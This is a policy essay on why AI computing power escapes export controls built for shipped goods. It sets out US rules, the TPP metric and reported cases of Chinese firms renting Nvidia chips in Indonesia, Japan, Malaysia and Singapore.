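# Why AI computing power is hard to control like a physical commodity

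## Why computing power does not behave like a shipped good

Computing power, or compute, is the capacity of chips to perform calculations. AI developers need a great deal of it to train a model (adjust its internal numbers against a mass of data until its output improves) and then to run the model for users. Since October 2022, the United States has tried to limit how much compute Chinese companies can obtain. Its main tool is export controls, which require a government license before listed goods, software or technology can be sent to certain places or users, or for certain uses. Officials designed those rules around shipments, but many customers use AI compute over a network while the chips stay where they are.

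### Chips, data centers and rented time

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models. The H100, sold by the US company Nvidia, is no longer the fastest, but it is still a common yardstick. According to Nvidia's specification, it has 80 gigabytes of memory, draws up to 700 watts and exchanges data with neighboring chips at 900 gigabytes a second. That speed matters because one chip would take too long to train a large model, so developers connect thousands of them into what is effectively a single machine.

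Such a machine needs a data center, a building with enough electricity, cooling and network capacity to keep it running. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, writes that large AI sites draw tens to hundreds of megawatts, and that air cooling alone is not enough once a rack of servers draws more than roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts. In Cruzes's comparison, training is the hardest work to relocate because the chips must keep exchanging results within tight time limits. Answering users' requests is somewhat easier to move, and batch data analysis is easier still.

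A cloud provider is a company that rents out computing power over a network. Tan (2026) explains in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that its customers can be anywhere in the world and never touch the hardware. Tan considers rented access more than sufficient for training the most capable models, for intelligence analysis and for most commercial work. Autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions still need chips on site. The company that runs the data center, called the operator, may not be the cloud provider. Some landlords lease out only floor space, power and cooling to tenants who bring their own servers. So one company can own the building, another can own the chips, a third can run the data center and a fourth can hold the customer contract.

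Customers can buy raw computing power or the use of a finished model. Someone who rents raw power gets machines for a period, loads software and data of their own choosing, and can leave with a newly trained model. Providers generally say they do not monitor what their customers run, according to Tan, although they have the technical means to do so. Someone who uses a finished model, such as a chatbot, sends a question to the company that runs it and gets an answer back. That user does not choose the calculations and never receives the model itself. (A determined user can collect a great many answers and train another model on them, so the boundary leaks a little.)

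### A cargo and an hour of chip time

Crude oil must be delivered before anyone can refine or burn it, so whoever uses it usually has it in their possession and at their location. Customs officers can measure a tanker's cargo in port and hold the ship. Enriched uranium is similar, but the stakes are higher. Inspectors account for it by weight, and no reactor can run on uranium that is in another country. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021) lists nuclear materials, weapons and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, among the exports that US law restricts. AI chips are dual-use goods, and the comparison with uranium is fairly accurate as long as they are in a crate.

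Computing power stops behaving like a shipped good once the chips are in use. An engineer in one country can run a job on chips in another, and only data crosses the border.

Computing time also cannot be stored, so an hour when a chip sits idle is lost. Inspectors cannot find a stockpile later, and the evidence of who used a chip is mostly in the provider's and customer's records. Because computing time is used as it is supplied, a provider can close a customer's account halfway through a job, whereas an oil exporter cannot stop a buyer from using oil already delivered.

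Chip time can also be divided into small shares. An operator can split one H100 into as many as seven separate parts, each with 10 gigabytes of memory, and rent them to unrelated customers. An oil trader can also sell to seven buyers, but each buyer takes away a measured quantity.

The largest difference between computing power and a shipped good is what remains after use. Oil is gone once it is burned, but chip time spent on training leaves a model, which is a file of numbers called weights. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Copying it costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, added the weights of certain advanced models to its control list if their developers kept them private.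 Four months later the agency announced that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed the entry, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports. A regulator that wants to keep a model out of the wrong hands therefore has most of its opportunities before the training run ends.

Computing power is more like uranium enrichment than uranium itself. Enrichment plants sell something rather like machine time, because a power company can deliver its own uranium and pay only for the work of enriching it. But the uranium has to physically enter and leave the plant, and inspectors can weigh it both times, whereas a cloud customer's data travels over a cable.

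The comparison with oil has limits. In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) compare national AI programs with the oil concessions of the twentieth century. They concede that oil can be produced only where it lies, while promoters describe AI as something every country can "grow". The promoters overstate their case, because according to Cruzes, a region without spare grid capacity, cooling or fiber cannot host large-scale training, however many chips it buys.

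### What can still be counted

Chips do share some useful traits with controlled materials. They are scarce, and few firms can make them. According to the University of Tübingen's *H100* data sheet, Nvidia designs the H100 and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures it, with 80 billion transistors on each chip. Tan describes a severe near-term shortage of substitute Chinese AI chips available for export. Chips are also physical objects, so officials can count them.

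US regulators count by arithmetic capacity as well as by the piece. Their measure is total processing performance, or TPP. The formula stands in the technical notes to entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, the entry for advanced chips, which BIS rewrote in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that a chip can perform each second. Chip makers conventionally count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" normally equals the operations per second on the data sheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip works on. If a chip handles several sizes, the highest result counts.

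Nvidia lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, with an asterisk because the figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. The legal measure, TPP, does not count this shortcut. The Tübingen data sheet halves the starred values to get the ordinary speed, here 1,979 trillion. Multiplying 1,979 by the bit length of 8 gives 15,832, or about 15,800 TPP. At 16 bits the chip runs half as fast on numbers twice as long, so the result is the same. At 64 bits, which scientific simulations often use, it performs only 67 trillion operations per second, which gives 4,288 TPP.

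The total processing performance (TPP) of individual chips can be added together. The regulations, as CustomsMobile reproduced them in August 2026, required applicants for AI chip licenses to state the combined TPP of all the chips in each export item. A shipment of 1,000 H100s would come to about 15.8 million.

TPP is a rate, though, like the horsepower of an engine. An H100 at full speed performs about seven quintillion 8-bit operations in an hour (1,979 trillion per second × 3,600 seconds), but its TPP is the same if it goes unused all year. You can't tell from TPP how long a chip ran, who used it or for what purpose. TPP is also an imperfect guide to useful output. NVIDIA cites benchmarks from April 2026 in which its newer B200 chip ran one model for about $0.02 per million tokens (fragments of text), against $0.09 on the H100. The two chips ran different software, which may explain part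 of the gap.

Legal measures of this sort have become outdated before. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains why US agencies abandoned an earlier one, composite theoretical performance. It had not kept up with changes in computer design, and it failed to distinguish machines built from cheap, widely sold processors from the specialized systems that worried defense officials.

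### How US export law is built

The chip controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its main grant of power, *§ 4812. Authority of the President* in the U.S. Code, covers the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items subject to US jurisdiction, whoever carries them out. It also covers the activities of "United States persons" anywhere in the world, but only in relation to a closed list that does not include training commercial AI models: nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, plants for making chemical weapons precursors, foreign maritime nuclear projects, and foreign military, security or intelligence services.

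Most of the weight therefore falls on the three acts, which the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter defines as follows.

- An *export* is the shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, in any manner. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts.
- A *reexport* is the shipment or transmission of an item from one foreign country to another, or the release of technology or source code to a foreign person outside the United States.
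- An *in-country transfer* is a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country.

The definition of an "item" covers commodities, software and technology, but not services such as the rental of computing power. Unlike an export or reexport, an in-country transfer does not require the item to move. If a data center abroad gives its chips a new purpose or a new user, one could argue that a transfer has taken place.

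BIS sets the detailed rules within this framework through the Export Administration Regulations. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) describes the regulations as controlling items that are going to specific destinations or are for designated end uses or end users. A chip may need a license because it is going to China. A chip going to a friendlier country may also need one if the buyer works on missiles or is on the Entity List, the US register of foreign organizations that face special restrictions.

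TSMC makes the H100 in Taiwan, so many of the chips never pass through an American port. US rules still apply to them through the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods made abroad with US technology or software. A shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia can therefore require the US government's permission.

Spacecraft are the one kind of object that can be exported under the regulations without moving. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) counts it as an export when a person in the United States transfers the "registration, control, or ownership" of certain spacecraft to a foreigner. A satellite, like a rented chip, does its work for someone far away, so its location is a poor guide to who benefits. The rule addresses that problem for satellites but does not extend to computers.

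### Why logging in from abroad was not an export

In October 2008 a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) whether its export rules applied to "grid and cloud computing". The agency's reply (BIS, 2009) guided policy for well over a decade. BIS reasoned that providing computational capacity was not subject to the rules because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. The provider therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality.

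The company had also asked who counts as the exporter when a foreign customer takes the results home. BIS answered that the customer, as the main beneficiary, would be the responsible party to the transaction but could not be the "exporter", because the regulations define an exporter as a person in the United States. The provider was not the exporter either, unless it was acting as the customer's agent, so on this reading the results could leave the country without anyone being legally their exporter.

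The opinion left some obligations in place. A provider that sent the customer controlled software, or manuals and instructions not available to the public, was still exporting those items. A provider also needed a license for the service itself if it knew the service would directly help a missile program in certain countries, or a chemical or biological weapons program anywhere. "Knowledge" in the regulations includes awareness of a high probability, but a provider that did not see what its customers ran, as this company described itself, would seldom have even that awareness.

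BIS had written a restriction on remote use of computers years before the AI boom. Companies could ship some powerful computers abroad without an individual license if nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria had no access to them, "either physically or computationally". BIS decided that this condition did not apply to a cloud that draws on many machines at once, because nobody can tell which machine a given user has reached.

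The Bureau of Industry and Security treated finished software similarly. Its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) dealt with customers who use a program on a US server without downloading it. They send in data and receive processed data back, so no software is exported, though technology may be. This is probably the nearest older analogue to using a finished AI model over the internet. DeButts (2014) counted it as the agency's third opinion on cloud services and thought the three together fully explained how providers could serve customers abroad without needing export authorization.

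The export rules applied even less to chips inside the United States. Tan points out that a sale to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if that company is a subsidiary of a foreign one. For chips going abroad, BIS could have attached conditions on remote use to its export licenses, but according to Tan, it had not historically done so.

In July 2026, Freshfields advised that US controls did not generally stop data centers from selling access to customers in countries where the chips themselves would need a license. Since November 19, 2026, a BIS rule has required a license for chips bound for data centers that provide more than 12,000,000 TPP (about 758 H100s) to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill the House passed in January 2026, would let BIS regulate remote access itself.

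### The parts that can separate, and who may claim them

Cargo papers usually list a sender, a receiver and a port, which together give an official most of the information needed to apply the law. An AI computing arrangement has more parts, and each can be in a different country.

The equipment is the easiest part to find, because it is large and uses a lot of power. The company that owns the chips may be incorporated somewhere else, and its ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of ownership) in a third place. The beneficial owner, the person who really controls the company, may not appear on any public register. The technicians who maintain the machines and the engineers who write and launch the training runs may be in different countries from the machines and from each other. The engineers may log in through an account that belongs to a reseller or a subsidiary, while the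 end user, for whom the computing is done, is a different party. Funding can come from investors or lenders with no other visible role.

International law gives governments several grounds for claiming authority over such an arrangement. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes the two that matter most for data centers. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate conduct that takes place on its territory or has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it may regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. The United States and China both use the nationality principle when they compel their companies to hand over data stored in other countries. The paper, which examines who operates data centers outside the United States, calls an operator's nationality a "jurisdictional hook" for its home government.

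Suppose a company registered in Singapore owns chips in Malaysia, a US firm operates the site, and engineers in Shanghai log in on behalf of a Chinese company. Malaysia can claim jurisdiction over the site because it is on Malaysian territory. The other three countries can claim jurisdiction by nationality: Singapore over the owner, the United States over the operator, and China over the engineers and their employer. The United States can also claim jurisdiction over the chips, because its export rules still apply to an item after it has left the country. That claim is based on where the technology came from, which does not fit comfortably under either territory or nationality.

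These claims overlap without canceling one another, but a claim gives a government much less than control. According to Richardson and colleagues, whether a government can stop a training run or see a customer's records depends on enforcement power, companies' cooperation and existing agreements between states. Cruzes similarly distinguishes legal sovereignty from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to observe a system and act on it. In the example, Malaysia could cut the power to the building without knowing whose job was running. The US operator can suspend the account but may know its holder only as a name on a contract. The Chinese company knows what the chips are computing but has the least reason to disclose it.

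## Three cases in which the parts lie in different countries

Companies have set up real arrangements much like the hypothetical one with a Singaporean owner, a Malaysian site and engineers in Shanghai. Newspaper investigations from 2025 describe three in some detail, and the provider's own filings support much of the account of one of them.

### INF Tech in Jakarta

INF Tech is a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health care. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, in Indonesia. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* retells the chain of sale as follows.

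1. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a Californian company that builds AI servers.
2. Aivres sold 32 server racks to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecom company, for about $100 million. Each rack holds 72 chips, which makes 2,304.
3. Indosat installed the racks at its site in Jakarta, where they were in place by October 2025.
4. INF Tech, under a contract with Indosat, uses the chips from a distance.

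Aivres first found INF Tech as a customer, and Indosat bought the racks only after INF Tech signed.

The companies' owners link the deal to more countries. Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States blacklisted in 2023, owns a third of Aivres's parent company, according to PC Gamer. Ooredoo, a Qatari company, bought 65% of Indosat in 2008, and a merger with Hutchison Asia Telecom Group created the present firm in 2022, according to Fortune (2026). INF Tech's founder, Qi Yuan, is a Chinese-born US citizen who also heads the AI institute at Fudan University in Shanghai. University representatives reportedly sat in on the negotiations, but INF Tech signed the contract.

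US export law governed little besides the delivery to Jakarta. Nvidia's sale to Aivres took place inside the United States, so it was not an export, and Nvidia could supply Aivres, a US company, even though Inspur, which held a stake in it, was on the Entity List. The delivery crossed a border, but BIS began to require licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia only in November 2026, as Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* explains, and none of Indosat, INF Tech and Fudan was on the Entity List. Under the reasoning BIS had given in 2009, the rules did not cover the rental at all. Lawyers considered the whole arrangement legal.

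Because Qi is a US citizen, the US rule on military, intelligence and weapons work by "United States persons" also applies to Qi, even in Shanghai. INF Tech told the Journal that it does no research with military applications. If that is true, the rule does not cover its work, but the claim cannot be checked from the published reports.

Indonesia has the clearest claim to authority, since the racks are on its territory and an Indonesian company runs them. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, told the Journal that American and Chinese customers face the same rules, and that Indosat supports any customer that meets them. China can claim authority over INF Tech, which worries critics. According to Tom's Hardware, they argue that Beijing can compel any Chinese company to cooperate with the state, whatever the company does today. So the dispute was mostly about whether the law should allow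 the deal.

The same sale would now need a license. Even if each Blackwell chip had only the TPP of an H100, 2,304 of them would total about 36 million TPP, three times the threshold in the November 2026 rule for sites that serve Chinese companies.

Much of the story depends on unnamed people who knew about the talks. The Indonesian operator supports the account of the hardware in an Intelligent CIO APAC interview, where it reports 10 megawatts of live capacity and says it was among the first to switch on this type of Blackwell system. The interview doesn't establish what INF Tech has trained, what rent it pays or whether anyone at Fudan shares the machines. PC Gamer wrote that the chips "made their way to China", but the Journal reported that they were in Jakarta.

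### Tencent in Osaka and Sydney

Tencent, the Chinese company behind the messaging service WeChat, reportedly got access to chips through Datasection, a cloud provider listed in Tokyo. Datasection's filings describe nearly all of the arrangement but do not name the customer.

On July 4, 2025, Datasection's board approved the purchase of 625 servers containing 5,000 B200 chips from Giga Computing of Taiwan, according to the company's *Notice Regarding the Acquisition of Fixed Assets* (2025). In a press release the same day, Datasection (2025) said it was building the cluster in Osaka at the request of a potential client, "one of the world's largest cloud service providers". The order arrived within a week through a business partner, NowNaw Japan, according to Datasection's *Notice Regarding Receipt of Large-Scale Order* (2025). NowNaw is a small firm for such a role, founded in October 2022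 with capital of 10 million yen and 90% owned by its representative director. The first servers reached the data center in August.

A larger site followed in Australia. In December 2025 Datasection (2025) reported that it had re-signed its agreement for a Sydney data center because the chips had changed from the B200 to the newer B300. The customer would pay extra for exclusive use of the cluster. Sydney accounts for 10,000 chips, according to DIGITIMES. The filings therefore point to 5,000 B200s and 10,000 B300s for the Tencent deal, not quite the 15,000 B200s that Tan and others give. The Sydney building was still under construction in December, so two-thirds of the chips were on order or on their way when the press reported that Tencent had access to them.

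The Financial Times, quoted by Wccftech, reported contracts worth more than $1.2 billion with one large customer for a significant portion of the 15,000 chips. People familiar with the matter told the paper that the customer was Tencent and that it dealt with Datasection through a third party. A person who had learned of the connection through business dealings gave Barron's a similar account. Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, answered, "I don't say yes; I don't say no," according to Asianet Newsable.

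The prices are better documented than the customer. MEXC reports that the Osaka chips cost $272 million and that the three-year contract for their use is worth $406 million. If all 5,000 chips are available around the clock for three years, the customer pays about $3.10 per chip per hour. The contract is worth about one and a half times the purchase price of the chips, before power and other running costs, which helps explain why a provider would build a cluster for a single client.

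Datasection owns the chips, so Japanese law applies to Datasection, NowNaw and the Osaka site, and Australian law applies in Sydney. China can make demands of Tencent. US export rules still applied to the chips when they moved from Taiwan to Japan, but the rules did not prohibit renting them to a Chinese company, and Tan describes such rentals as perfectly legal at the time. Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China’s Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service* quotes an Nvidia spokesperson as saying that the rules allow approved firms to run clouds outside controlled countries "by design".

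Japan and Australia are not among the countries for which Yicai Global reports new license requirements. A similar order today would need a license because of who the customer is, which is hard to establish in this case. An official who looked only at the company the order came through would find a Japanese firm with a Japanese owner. The filings and news reports don't show where Tencent's engineers are or what they run on the chips.

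### Hard drives in Malaysia

In the Malaysian case, the users traveled to the chips, which reverses the usual pattern. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes how four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in early March 2025. Each carried a suitcase with 15 hard drives, which together held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. Their employer, a Chinese AI developer that the article does not name, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center.

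The company had decided against sending the data over the internet because that could take months. At a steady 100 megabits per second, 80 terabytes would take about 74 days. A line ten times as fast would need about a week, so the company's estimate implies a fairly slow connection. Staff in China spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and adjusting the training program, since large changes would be difficult once the drives had left. The engineers then loaded the data, trained the model and took home several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters, less than a hundredth of the amount of data they had carried out.

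In July 2024 the company had used the same data center through a subsidiary in Singapore. Late that year, as Nvidia and its vendors audited end users more strictly, the data center's operator asked the company to work through a Malaysian entity instead. The company registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as the parent. Huang and Lin report that the companies thought a local entity might attract less scrutiny. The engineers had also split the drives among four suitcases to avoid raising suspicion at Malaysian customs.

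That is evidence that the people involved expected awkward questions, but it doesn't prove that they broke a law. The data came from China and the finished model went back there, so neither was exported from the United States. Renting the servers wasn't an export either, as in the Jakarta case. US law still applied to the chips and to the companies that had sold them. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned US companies to take steps to prevent customers from using US chips to train Chinese AI models. The engineers had flown out two months earlier, though they may still have been at work when the warning came. Huang and Lin conclude that the layers of intermediaries in such deals make it unclear whether anyone is violating US rules or guidance.

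Malaysia could act against the data center, the local entity and the engineers while they were there. Its government said it was verifying the reports, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). Singapore had jurisdiction over the earlier subsidiary. Its authorities have said they have no legal duty to enforce other countries' export controls, but will not condone businesses using a link with Singapore to get around them.

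Of the three cases, this one has the least detail about equipment and money. The article doesn't give the chip model, the owner of the servers or the rent. If each server held eight chips, as Datasection's do, the 300 servers would hold about 2,400, close to INF Tech's total, but that is a guess. Huang and Lin describe one investor in a different Malaysian project. Adam Ooi, a director at a family office, put $5 million into a fund that buys AI servers and leases them out. The fund manager signed up customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia, then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers. Such an investor helps pay for the chips without needing to know what anyone uses them for.

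### The parts side by side

| | INF Tech | Tencent | Hard drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | About 2,300 Blackwells in Jakarta | 5,000 B200s in Osaka; 10,000 B300s for Sydney | About 300 servers in Malaysia |
| Owner of the chips | Indosat, Indonesia | Datasection, Japan | Unknown |
| Operator | Indosat | Datasection | Unnamed Malaysian data center |
| Party to the rental | INF Tech itself | NowNaw Japan, as intermediary | A Singaporean subsidiary, later a Malaysian entity |
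| Engineers | Location unreported; remote access | Location unreported | Flew from China to the site |
| End user | INF Tech, Shanghai | Tencent, China, according to unnamed sources | Unnamed Chinese developer |
| Money | About $100 million for the racks; rent unknown | Over $1.2 billion in rental contracts | Unknown |
| Host state's law | Indonesia | Japan and Australia | Malaysia |
| What US law reached | Delivery of the racks; Qi as a US citizen, for military and weapons work only | Sale of the servers | The chips and their sellers |
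| Whom Chinese law reached | INF Tech | Tencent | The developer and its engineers |
| Lawful at the time | Sale and rental, according to lawyers | Rental, according to Tan and Nvidia | Unclear |
| In dispute | Whether the law should allow it | Who the customer is | Whether the intermediaries hid a breach |

Even the clearer entries in the table could be in doubt if the operator acquired the chips on its customer's behalf. The United States introduced rules in 2023 to curb shipments of restricted chips that others acquire for Chinese companies. Indosat bought its racks only after INF Tech had signed, and Datasection planned the Osaka cluster at its client's request. It is sensible for a provider to wait for a customer before buying expensive equipment, but the more the customer commits in advance, and the more exclusively it uses the equipment, the more the rental resembles a purchase made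 on its behalf. No published account of INF Tech or Tencent shows that an operator made such a purchase. The evidence on Alibaba bears more directly on this question.

### ByteDance and Alibaba in Southeast Asia

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centers. *Top Chinese Firms Train AI Overseas to Access Nvidia Chips* (Tanna, 2025) notes that the newspaper relied on two people with direct knowledge and that Reuters could not immediately verify the account. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) identifies the chips as Nvidia's H20, which the United States had barred from China that April.

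In 2026, ByteDance was working with a Southeast Asian firm, Aolani Cloud, to install about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia, according to Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026), which summarizes another Wall Street Journal investigation. The systems would contain roughly 36,000 chips, more than fifteen times INF Tech's number, and could cost over $2.5 billion. ByteDance is also expanding in its own name. Thailand approved a TikTok infrastructure project worth about $24.8 billion in 2026, Yicai Global reports, but the public figures don't show which chips it will use.

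Aolani's supplier was Aivres, which had also sold Indosat its racks. The New York Times found in September 2026 that Aivres had exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to Southeast Asia in under two years, and that the servers ultimately served Chinese customers including ByteDance and Alibaba. Asia Times, which relays the finding, calls Aivres a subsidiary of Inspur, whereas PC Gamer described a weaker link, a one-third stake in Aivres's parent. Eastern Mirror reports that Inspur renamed its Californian business Aivres after the 2023 blacklisting and kept the same offices and workforce. If that is right, the first sale in the INF Tech chain looks less like routine domestic trade, even though Aivres was never on the Entity List. Nvidia has since said it does not plan to sell to Aivres.

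The Alibaba case is the best documented. Alibaba set up a Singapore company, Apex Enterprise Solutions, in July 2023. According to corporate records cited in *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026), Apex signed a service agreement in January 2024 with Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that rents out Nvidia chips, and paid it up to nearly $474 million in advance that June. A person close to Alibaba called the payment a deposit, which is normal for young cloud companies that wait for a guaranteed customer before they buy chips. Megaspeed's chip imports began within a week of the payment.

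Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, found that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary had also pledged IT and network equipment to Apex as security for its obligations. The pledge was still active in November 2026. Alibaba's unit was therefore customer, financier and secured creditor at once, while the Malaysian company remained the owner on paper.

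Internal Megaspeed records from 2024 and 2025, which Reuters reviewed, include a refundable deposit from Apex of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, or about $3.4 million each, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). The Malaysian subsidiary ordered 249 Blackwell modules from Aivres for $804 million, or about $3.2 million each. The two entries may describe different configurations, but if they are comparable, Apex's deposit would have covered the purchase of the machines it was renting. Another agreement, for $1.1 billion, specifies 44,820 petaflops of added capacity (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second), which suits a customer that cares about the amount of computing rather than which machines supply it.

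The records list contract approvals, and some of the amounts overlap. Reuters could not establish which transactions went ahead, who used all the equipment or whether anyone obtained the necessary US licenses. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) also states that the documents do not show hardware reaching China or Chinese companies logging in.

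On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department put Apex on the Entity List. It cited a significant risk that Apex and six other companies were, or could become, involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorized users, and it now refuses licenses to supply them by default. Alibaba called the listing erroneous and said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips. Alibaba's denial addresses where the chips went, but not how much computing Alibaba did on chips that stayed in Southeast Asia.

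## The view that control should follow the chips

A regulator looking at Alibaba's dealings with Megaspeed could regulate the customer, the financier, the provider or the machines. US policy began by regulating the machines. The case for that approach is stronger than the rentals in Jakarta and Osaka suggest, although remote use has made it look dated.

### The case for controlling hardware

Developers need data, algorithms and compute to train a model. Anyone who has the data and the algorithms can copy them, but nobody can copy an advanced chip without an extremely expensive factory. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues built on this contrast in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), probably the best-known argument for governing AI through compute. They named four properties that make compute governable:

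- It is *detectable*, because a large training run needs a big site that draws a great deal of power.
- It is *excludable*, because a government can keep chips away from particular people.
- It is *quantifiable*, because officials can count chips and the operations they perform.
- It comes from a *concentrated supply chain*, so a government needs the cooperation of only a few companies.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 proposed control mechanisms from an engineer's standpoint. Ansari adds that hardware rules are workable only while few firms can make advanced chips, and thinks that period is ending.

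Another argument for controlling hardware is that a chip's location largely determines who can switch it off. Foreign officials cannot inspect an H100 in Shanghai, nor can foreign companies suspend its user. If the chip is in Jakarta, Indonesia can cut the power, Indosat can end the contract and Washington can threaten to withhold the next delivery. INF Tech can run the same calculations in either place, but in Jakarta people outside China can cut off its access. Keeping chips out of China therefore has some value even when Chinese companies rent the same chips abroad.

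### The four properties when the user is elsewhere

A data center can be detected even when its customers are far away, but detecting it doesn't reveal who they are. Ansari notes that infrared imaging can reveal undeclared data centers by their heat. Individual jobs are much harder to see. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, a language model from 2022, which used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training, an average of 150 kilowatts. That is 1.5% of the 10 megawatts that Indosat reports in Jakarta. Someone reading the site's electricity meter could tell that the machines were busy, but could hardly pick out a run of that size or learn who had ordered it.

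Renting weakens excludability the most. Sastry and colleagues' argument works if a company that cannot get chips cannot get computing, but a company can rent computing without owning chips. According to Ansari, chip export controls rest on the assumption that someone can check the end user after the sale, detect diversion through third countries and stop restricted parties from renting equivalent power. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities. A provider can still exclude a remote user by closing the account, but the government then has to rely on the provider.

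Counting a site's chips still gives officials a useful upper limit on how much training anyone could have done there in a given period. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. At their full theoretical speed on 16-bit numbers, 2,304 H100s would need about 51 days to perform that many, and a real run would take longer. The count does not show how the site divided its computing time among its customers.

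Engineers have proposed chips that measure their own use. One design Ansari describes spreads small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. The blocks hold a usage allowance that shrinks with every authorized computation, and 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. The H100 already has counters for its operations, but Nvidia built them for debugging and software can reach them, so Ansari considers them weak against a determined cheat. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop proper metering, and that the metering would take another four years to spread widely enough. Even then, the meter would record how much work the chip did but not who the customer was.

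Remote use affects the concentration of the supply chain less than it affects the other properties, because concentration matters before anyone has installed a chip. Nvidia and TSMC are no harder to regulate when the eventual user is in another country. The rental market is harder to regulate. Indosat, Datasection, Aolani and Megaspeed are separate companies in at least three countries, and none of them was an obvious target for a chip regulator a few years ago.

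### Licenses by destination

The basic tool is a license requirement that depends on where the chip is going. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, extended the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the agency considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement applies to transfers within the five countries as well as deliveries to them, so a Malaysian company that resells servers to another Malaysian company may need US permission. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

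Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. Two identical shipments could therefore go to neighboring buildings in Malaysia, and only the one for the Malaysian operator would need a license. The exemption makes some sense as a precaution against smuggling, because an American parent has staff and assets that US courts can easily reach. It also makes a supposedly geographical rule depend partly on nationality. And it gives no assurance about who rents the chips afterwards, which the rule addresses in a separate provision on remote use.

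If the requirement had been in force in 2025, Aivres would have needed a license for Indosat's racks even if officials had never heard of INF Tech. A license application lets BIS ask what the buyer intends to do with the chips and attach conditions before they leave. Officials lose most of their bargaining power once the chips have arrived, and the new requirement does little about machines that a Malaysian or Indonesian operator already has and does not plan to move.

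Trade can also shift to places that are not on BIS's list, a common problem with lists of countries. Commerce says it will consider responding to governments that tolerate evasion of the rule with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower standing in the US export control system. It will also consider penalties for the companies involved.

### Foundries and inspectors

A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips might design its own and have a foreign factory make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) addressed this route with rules for foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs) and for the firms that package the finished silicon. If the bureau has not approved or authorized the designer, the foundry must presume that an advanced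 logic chip is a controlled data-center chip unless it can show otherwise.

The November 2026 rule left chip designers based in certain countries, or with parent companies there, fewer ways around that presumption. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the change gives the government oversight of companies that seek advanced manufacturing in third countries. Foundry checks fit the theory better than any other instrument because there are few factories to supervise and the check happens before the chip exists, so nobody can have rented it out yet. But these checks do not help control a chip that Nvidia designed, TSMC made and a legitimate buyer installed.

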